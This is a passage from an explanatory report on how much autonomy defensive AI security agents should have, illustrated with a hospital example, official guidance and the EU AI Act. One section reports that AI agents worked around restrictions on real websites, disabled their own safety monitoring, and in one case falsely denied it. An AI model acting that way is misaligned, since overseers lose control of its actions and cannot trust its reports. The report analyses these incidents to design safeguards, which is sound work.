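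### A laptop, a payment server and a backup system

Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would affect little else. How high the confidence must be depends on the target. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is a real attack, *D* the extra damage if the response waits for a person, and *W* the cost of acting against something healthy. Acting at once is better on average when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or

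*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

The table applies this to the hospital. Its losses are invented and expressed in hours of staff time. The payroll server represents any server that makes payments.

| Action | Cost if wrong (*W*) | Extra damage from waiting (*D*) | Lowest *p* for acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the clerk's laptop | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Isolate the payroll server in a quiet week | 50 | 200 | 20% |
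| Isolate the payroll server two days before payday | 1,000 | 200 | 83% |
| Disconnect the backup system for a night | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Delete backups that look infected | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |

Disconnecting a clerk's laptop automatically is easy to justify, because only one person loses the use of it, the clerk can borrow another, and an analyst can reconnect it with a click.

Disconnecting the payroll server affects far more people, because every employee depends on it. An analyst can reconnect it just as quickly, but that may not undo the harm, because if the hospital misses the bank's deadline for wages, staff are paid late even if the server was offline for only an hour. A SOC should therefore ask whether anyone could reverse an action's effects, as well as the action itself. The answer can depend on dates such as the bank's deadline, which an agent that sees only logs may not have.

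For the backup system, the type of action can matter more than the target. Ransomware gangs often try to destroy backups to force victims to pay, so disconnecting the system early can save the hospital's only means of recovery. If the alarm was false, the hospital usually loses one night's copies. Nobody can undo the deletion of suspicious backups, however, and if the system is already disconnected, waiting another hour before deleting them gives an intruder little advantage. Even disconnection can be the wrong choice if engineers are using the backups to restore the pharmacy system.

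In Canale's run, 21 of the 24 automatic isolations were correct, which gives a *p* of about 88%. At that value, the hospital could automate every action in the table except deletion. But the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the agent would make about one correct isolation a week and 14 wrong ones, and *p* would be about 7%. The hospital could then still isolate laptops and disconnect the backup system automatically, but isolating the payroll server would need a person's approval even in a quiet week.

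### Mistakes that spread or go unnoticed

A person on the loop reduces the harm from a wrongful action by reversing it early. If the agent isolates the clerk's laptop at two in the morning and an analyst releases it at seven, the mistake does almost no harm. But somebody has to notice the mistake, and nobody complains about a missing backup until they need it. After disconnecting the backup system, the agent's software should keep alerting a named person until that person reconnects it or confirms that it should stay offline.

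Many small actions can also add up to a wide reach. Suppose a harmless software update makes 300 laptops behave strangely on the same morning. An agent that judges each laptop separately could isolate all of them, and each isolation would look minor and reversible by itself. Together they would stop much of the hospital's work, and the help desk could not reconnect 300 machines in minutes. The hospital could let the agent isolate five machines an hour and require approval for any more. Waiting for approval would give a real attack some extra time on a sixth machine, but the need for a sixth isolation within an hour is a good reason to wake somebody up.

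Wrongful containment may also happen when it does far more harm than average. In Canale's example, the automatic policy isolated an engineer during an incident. Emergency repairs look like an intrusion because they involve unusual hours, powerful accounts and many systems. If the agent disables the account of an engineer who is restoring the pharmacy system from home at two in the morning, the outage lasts longer. A list of engineers on duty and repairs in progress would help the agent avoid some of these errors.

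### Agents that exceeded their instructions

All of this assumes that the agent stays within the powers the hospital gives it. Reports from two leading developers in October 2026 suggest that instructions alone do not guarantee that it will.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One of the agents then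 falsely denied doing so.

These agents were not defending networks, and published incidents do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The incidents still matter for containment because a containment agent needs the power to disable accounts and disconnect machines. If the hospital tells its agent to stop an intruder but forbids it to touch the pharmacy system, the agent might treat the ban as one more obstacle. It is safer to give the agent's account no access to the pharmacy system's controls. The university's investigation agent was similarly limited to read-only tools. The software should also record every action in a log that the agent cannot change, so that analysts do not have to rely on the agent's own report of what it did.

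In an interview with the security podcast KBKast (2026), Sean Duca, co-founder of a company that sells governed autonomous defence, separates an agent's confidence from its permission to act. In his view, the agent can act only within limits that it cannot set or exceed. An agent that is 99% sure the pharmacy system is infected would still have to ask before acting outside those limits.

Duca also describes a trial period in "shadow mode", in which the system makes decisions without carrying them out, and a threshold of 85% agreement. Like accuracy in triage, overall agreement means little when nearly all alerts are harmless, so the hospital should measure agreement separately for attacks and harmless alerts, and for each kind of action.

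### The outage at the National Security Agency

People can also do widespread damage when they act in a hurry. On 17 November 2026, an internal system that US National Security Agency (NSA) employees use to share classified information went down (ABC News, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, 2026). The director of national intelligence and several other sources traced the outage to the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026) reported on 20 November that the network seemed to be working again.

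The NSA's outage was one of several that month at government agencies and large companies. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports that officials found no evidence that a cyberattack caused them. The officials repeatedly blamed patching but did not say that AI had found the flaws, though several members of Congress did. In *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It’s Finding Too Many Things*, Gil (2026) reports that a congressional official explained that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle.

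Hurried patching reportedly caused the outage, not an agent acting alone, so the outage is not evidence against autonomy as such. It does show that a protective action can take down the system it is meant to protect. Geer's essay proposes letting commanders release AI-written patches instantly instead of waiting for sign-off and a maintenance window. Geer expects mathematical proofs to show that a patch fixes the flaw without breaking the program. But a proof about one program does not show that dozens of patches will work together across a large network. A maintenance window also gives engineers time to try a patch on a few machines first.

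Slowing down also has risks. Starks quotes Representative Jim Himes, who accepts that faster patching could cause more outages but calls the current pace vital. Officials also said they had seen no sign of adversaries exploiting the time it takes to install patches. That is mildly reassuring about short delays, though officials might not yet have noticed a successful intruder. A sensible compromise for the hospital is to patch a test copy of the pharmacy system first, then one ward, and then the rest within a day or two.

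### Which actions to authorise in advance

Some alerts are reliable enough to justify an immediate response even where attacks are rare. Tracebit's *How do I respond to an AI driven attack* recommends automatic action when someone triggers a canary, a decoy that no legitimate user has reason to touch. Tracebit argues that because canary alerts are almost never false, software can revoke the intruder's access without waiting for triage. The company sells canaries, but its argument is narrower than the general case for autonomy and more convincing. The hospital could put a fake staff database on the payroll server and disable any account that opens it. A curious administrator might occasionally lose access for an hour, and an intruder who never opens the decoy would not trigger the alert.

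Disabling an account does not require a language model, because an ordinary playbook can do it faster than an agent can reason about it. An agent is more useful for alerts that need interpretation, but it is also more likely to be wrong about them.

When a full response is too risky to automate, a smaller automatic one may give a person more time to decide. Two days before payday, the agent could block the payroll server's connections to unfamiliar outside addresses while leaving its link to the bank open. This would hinder the theft of staff records without stopping wages. It would not remove the intruder, so a person would still have to decide within minutes whether to isolate the server.

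The hospital also has to decide what happens if that person does not answer. Duca's system hands everything back to a person when it fails, which is a good rule only if someone is available to take over. For the laptop and the backup system, the agent can act first and report afterwards. For the payroll server, the hospital could keep the partial block in place and call a second person after ten minutes. It should never allow the agent to delete backups because nobody has answered, since the deletion can wait until morning.

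## Official guidance on human approval, and who answers for a mistake

Government cyber security agencies have published two joint documents that can help the hospital decide which of its agent's actions should wait for a person's approval. Both are advisory, and binding law adds few requirements for an agent that only defends a network. If something goes wrong, the hospital will still have to say who was responsible.

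### What six agencies want a person to approve

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers language-model agents in any kind of work, including defence. On human approval, the agencies recommend that:

- an agent should not take a high-impact action without a person's prior approval
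- a person should review or approve actions where a mistake would be costly, such as resetting a system, sending traffic out of the network or deleting critical records
- requests to delete logs or audit records should wait until a person has approved them
- the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent.

Their main reason is that a wrong decision can do a lot of damage or be hard to reverse. One of their scenarios helps explain the rule about logs. In it, an agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall's logs, because somebody outside the IT team asked it to and its permissions allowed it. Investigators would then lose the records they need to find out what happened.

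The agencies do not explain why the agent should have no say in which actions need approval, but the rule makes sense because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge its risk.

Elsewhere the agencies are stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They probably mean this as a starting point, because they also recommend giving agents more access and autonomy in stages, as testing justifies it, and an agent limited to low-risk tasks would have no high-impact actions for anyone to approve. Taken literally, the advice would rule out most containment, since actions such as isolating a payroll server are not low-risk.

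The larger gap is that the agencies tell operators to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but not by how much harm waiting would do. This matters when ransomware is spreading towards the backup system and the agent needs permission to disconnect it. The hospital could approve that action in advance, as Ghanem suggests, but the agencies do not make clear whether one "prior human approval" can cover a class of actions.

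### Systems that run physical plant

The other document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. In a hospital, these include operating theatre ventilation, fire alarms and electronic door locks.

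The nine agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, where safety means preventing physical harm. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Their reasons include the following:

- Models can hallucinate and may be too unreliable for critical decisions.
- When AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.
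- Operators know things about the situation that the system does not.
- Staff who stay involved keep the skills they will need in an emergency.

The agencies also mention that an AI system may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. Adding a person does not fix that, since people are usually slower still. The agencies recommend making sure that equipment can fall back on conventional automation or manual control, which is more useful here.

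A security agent would not normally make safety decisions. The agencies place language models mostly on office networks, and they list autonomous defence among the uses of AI there. But a security decision can still affect physical safety. Suppose the agent finds malware on a computer that engineers are using to monitor the theatre ventilation, and isolates the computer. Even if the agent was right about the malware, nobody is now monitoring the air supply. The hospital should list such computers and make sure the agent cannot isolate them without approval.

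| | Agents in general | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026, by six agencies | December 2025, by nine agencies |
| What a person should approve | High-impact actions and those where a mistake is costly | Critical operations, and most active control of equipment by AI |
| Who sets the rules | The system's designers or operators | The plant's owners and operators |
| Main concern | Damage that is large or hard to reverse | Physical harm to people or property |
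| Status | Recommendations | Explicitly voluntary |

A hospital that ignores this advice breaks no law by doing so, though after a serious incident it may have to explain why.

### Does the EU AI Act require oversight of defensive agents?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override or stop them, and stay alert to automation bias. An agent that a SOC uses solely for cybersecurity will usually fall outside this rule.

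One high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, meaning critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The list does not include hospitals, so the hospital's agent would be outside this category even without that exclusion.

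The European Commission's draft guidelines take the same approach. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), AI that monitors an electricity grid's networks for cyber attacks is not high-risk under the guidelines, but AI that monitors the grid's stability by looking for anomalies in its operating data is. The two tools might read some of the same data, but only the second would need human oversight under Article 14.

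The exclusion has limits, because systems can also be high-risk as safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. A component can qualify because its failure would endanger people, even if its maker never intended it for safety. The European Commission gives the example of lift-door software, which its provider may have designed for efficiency but which could injure someone if it failed. By the same logic, a security function that could switch off an infusion pump might count as a safety component. The exception in Recital 55 appears in a passage on critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether it would cover the pump's security function.

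The word "solely" matters too, because the Act's high-risk category for employment could apply if the hospital also used the agent's records to judge the payroll clerk's performance.

None of this is settled. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

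Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies. It postponed the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure, employment and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

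### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The best-known US policy on military autonomy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not require a person to approve what a cyber agent does. Other military rules and the law of armed conflict still apply.

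SOC staff are understandably unsure which rules apply to them. Thurner and colleagues found that practitioners in the EU contradicted each other about the law. One was convinced that there were no regulations "at all", while another called the rules "showstoppers", especially for automation. The first view is closer to correct for the AI Act's oversight rules if a tool is used purely for security, but data protection law still applies to an agent that reads employees' emails.

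### Do trust and governance lag behind capability?

Four researchers at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point argue that these gaps are part of a wider problem. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, describe a "control deficit", a growing gap between what agents can do and people's ability to secure, trust and govern them. They think it sustains itself as follows:

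1. Agents are unreliable, hard to understand and open to manipulation, so operators do not trust them.
2. Organisations that do not trust agents delay using them.
3. Policymakers therefore have little experience to draw on and write rules that are too strict or too loose.
4. Attackers adopt the same technology without waiting, which puts pressure on defenders to use agents before anyone has solved the original problems.

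This is expert opinion, based on published research and three months of weekly discussions, and the researchers describe it as interpretive. Their case on governance is good because the agencies' guidance is voluntary, the EU's oversight rules mostly do not cover security tools, and the Pentagon's directive does not cover cyberspace. Their claim that no organisation has specifically addressed the challenges of autonomous AI is too strong, since the six agencies' guidance does so, though it does not deal with the military operations that most concern West Point.

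The second step fits commercial SOCs less well. Many of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted to adopt language models despite their concerns, because they feared falling behind competitors and attackers. One said there was "no turning back now". The problem can also be too much trust, as in Microsoft's phishing trial, where analysts too readily believed the agent's wrong "harmless" verdicts.

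### How review can lapse without anyone deciding to stop it

For a study published in August 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The group included nine security engineers, seven analysts, six managers or security chiefs, and three specialists who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models, and most worked in Western Europe. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to volunteer, so the results may not represent SOC staff in general.

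Participants rated five risks of language models, and over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview. One SOC manager said that people who use a model every day and see it work could start skipping the review because that is easier. They could keep skipping it until the model is making more and more of the decisions and "we are not even noticing it".

At the hospital, the written policy would still say that an analyst approves every isolation, so managers might not notice the change either.

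The manager was describing a fear rather than something that had happened. However, a few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. Others said that experienced colleagues checked it by hand. Interviews cannot show how often people make such checks, and the researchers warn that participants may have exaggerated how careful they were.

A SOC could look for the problem in its own records. If the typical approval took two minutes in spring and takes five seconds in autumn, analysts may have become much faster, or they may have stopped reading. Recording whether they opened the evidence would help to tell which.

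Participants attributed over-reliance to inexperience, time pressure, fatigue, and models' ability to sound convincing when they are wrong. They also said that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. The study did not measure this effect, but if it is real, an approver who was added so that somebody is accountable may feel that the decision was partly the agent's.

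A security chief asked who would be responsible for a model's mistake: "The analyst? The SOC manager? The CISO? The vendor?" (A CISO is a chief information security officer.) The study does not answer this question. The same participant expected customers hit by ransomware to want accountability and not to care about the technology behind the mistake.

### Reliability and accountability are separate arguments

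There are two different reasons to involve a person: people catch some of the agent's mistakes, and somebody must be able to explain a decision, put things right and face the consequences. The official guidance uses both reliability and accountability as reasons. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want approval where errors have serious consequences, and want organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. CISA and its partners write that humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety.

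The two arguments lead to different conclusions when the agent makes fewer mistakes than the person. Suppose the hospital's agent isolates 1,000 computers in a year and is wrong about ten, while the hospital's analysts would have been wrong about 30. On reliability alone, the hospital should let the agent decide. But if one of the ten mistakes cuts off a ward's medication records, patients can still reasonably ask who judged the risk acceptable, and the agent cannot pay compensation or lose its job.

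Dotterrer and colleagues raise the same issue about the law of armed conflict, which relies on human judgement about questions such as whether an attack would cause disproportionate harm. They ask how anyone can be sure that a military operation complies if no person is weighing those questions. But they also cite research suggesting that agents can sometimes act in the spirit of the law without a human in the loop, and they think agents may make fewer mistakes than people under stress.

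The accountability argument is persuasive, but it does not show that a person must approve each action. A hospital's chief surgeon answers for the surgical department without attending every operation. The head of the SOC could likewise answer for all automatic isolations if they had decided which computers the agent may isolate and how many mistakes are tolerable, and had the power to change those limits or switch the agent off.

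Whoever answers for a mistake would also need good records. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, several agents share a task such as approving payments, and the result is wrong. Each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can work out what caused the error. Whoever is responsible could apologise but not explain the error or prevent it from happening again. The agencies recommend a single audit log of all exchanges between agents, which would make it easier to do both.

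### The reviewer who only takes the blame

A serious objection to human approval is that it can make someone responsible for decisions they don't really control. Imagine that one analyst on the hospital's night shift has about 20 seconds for each of 200 approval requests. The analyst approves nearly all of them, and one shuts down the pharmacy system. Because the analyst's name is in the log, investigators blame the analyst.

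The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This kind of approval may be worse than none, because it catches few mistakes and draws attention away from the managers who bought the agent and understaffed the night shift.

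Organisations may even find the arrangement convenient. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research showing that people forgive human mistakes much more readily than those of machines, so "our analyst made an error" may be easier to tell the public than "our agent did". This may also help explain why, in a study by Thurner and colleagues, managers emphasised the value of automation while analysts, who might expect to take the blame, emphasised checking by hand. However, the researchers did not design the study to compare roles.

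One reply is to give reviewers real control, including enough time, the relevant evidence and the authority to refuse. The AI Act takes this approach by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is the best answer when requests are few. It does not help the analyst with 200 requests, who has only 20 seconds for each regardless of training or authority.

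Another reply is that people should be responsible for what they control. The six agencies leave designers and operators to decide when approval is needed. If those people set up a process that no analyst could carry out properly, they should answer for the result. CISA and its partners recommend defining roles in advance, partly to avoid confusion about liability after an incident. But managers usually write those definitions and may be tempted to protect themselves.

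Another possible argument for requiring approval is that the prospect of blame makes people check more carefully, but this can help only if a careful reviewer could have found the mistake. An analyst who sees only the agent's summary cannot discover that the agent searched the wrong machine, however worried they are about blame. Analysts who expect punishment might also start refusing every request, which would leave real attacks uncontained.

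The objection seems right about overloaded reviewers, but the accountability argument still holds because someone else can answer for a mistake. Before the hospital makes an analyst responsible for approvals, it should test whether analysts can catch planted mistakes with the time and evidence they will have on the job. If they can't, the person who set the agent's limits should be responsible.

### Can approval work for thousands of agents?

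Critics also argue that human approval cannot scale, because even if each approval is quick, there can be too many for people to handle. Security chiefs told Thurner and colleagues that automation is essential because their systems trigger billions of alerts a day. That number probably counts raw events rather than the alerts that reach analysts. Still, one chief's company, which has more than 150,000 employees, already uses a language model to triage alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

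Dotterrer and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that requiring people to verify every action removes the benefit of autonomy, but checking too rarely lets errors build up unnoticed. They were discussing offensive operations, but the same trade-off applies to defence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them and can start other agents that operators may not see.

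Suppose a large company has 5,000 agents that each ask for approval twice a day. At one minute per request, review would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If approval were required only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and these made up one request in 50, review would take a little over three hours a day. The objection is therefore strong against requiring approval for every request, which the agencies do not ask for.

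Their examples could still produce far too many approval requests if a SOC followed them literally. One example is a checkpoint for traffic leaving the network, but an investigating agent may send such traffic every time it looks up a suspicious address on an outside service. A person could instead approve the service once and let the agent use it freely, while requests to contact any other destination wait for review.

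The six agencies also suggest that agents could approve each other's moderate-risk actions, with people joining in when the stakes are high. This would save people a lot of time, but it is a weak safeguard if the agents make the same mistakes. In AIDA, the alert-closing system, the challenger produced only weak objections when AIDA missed attacks. A fixed limit, such as five isolations an hour, does not depend on another model's judgement.

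Dotterrer and colleagues suggest that agents could flag the decisions they are unsure about. Because the agents' stated confidence is unreliable, these flags should only add to the approvals already required.

A more promising answer is to reduce the number of agents that can do serious harm. Dotterrer and colleagues describe a framework called the "Agents Rule of Two", which advises against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions all at once. A defensive agent easily ends up with all three, because it reads staff records, reads logs that an attacker can influence, and can disable accounts. The company could give only ten of its 5,000 agents the power to act and limit the rest to reading and reporting. Reviewers could then concentrate on requests from those ten. A wrong report from a reading agent could still mislead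 the ten, so reviewers would need to see the original log entries.

Some human checks can become more worthwhile as the number of agents grows. If 5,000 agents share the same instructions, one bad change to those instructions could cause 5,000 mistakes in a morning. But each change needs only one decision, which can usually wait a day, so a person has time to read the change, test it on a few agents and take responsibility for it.
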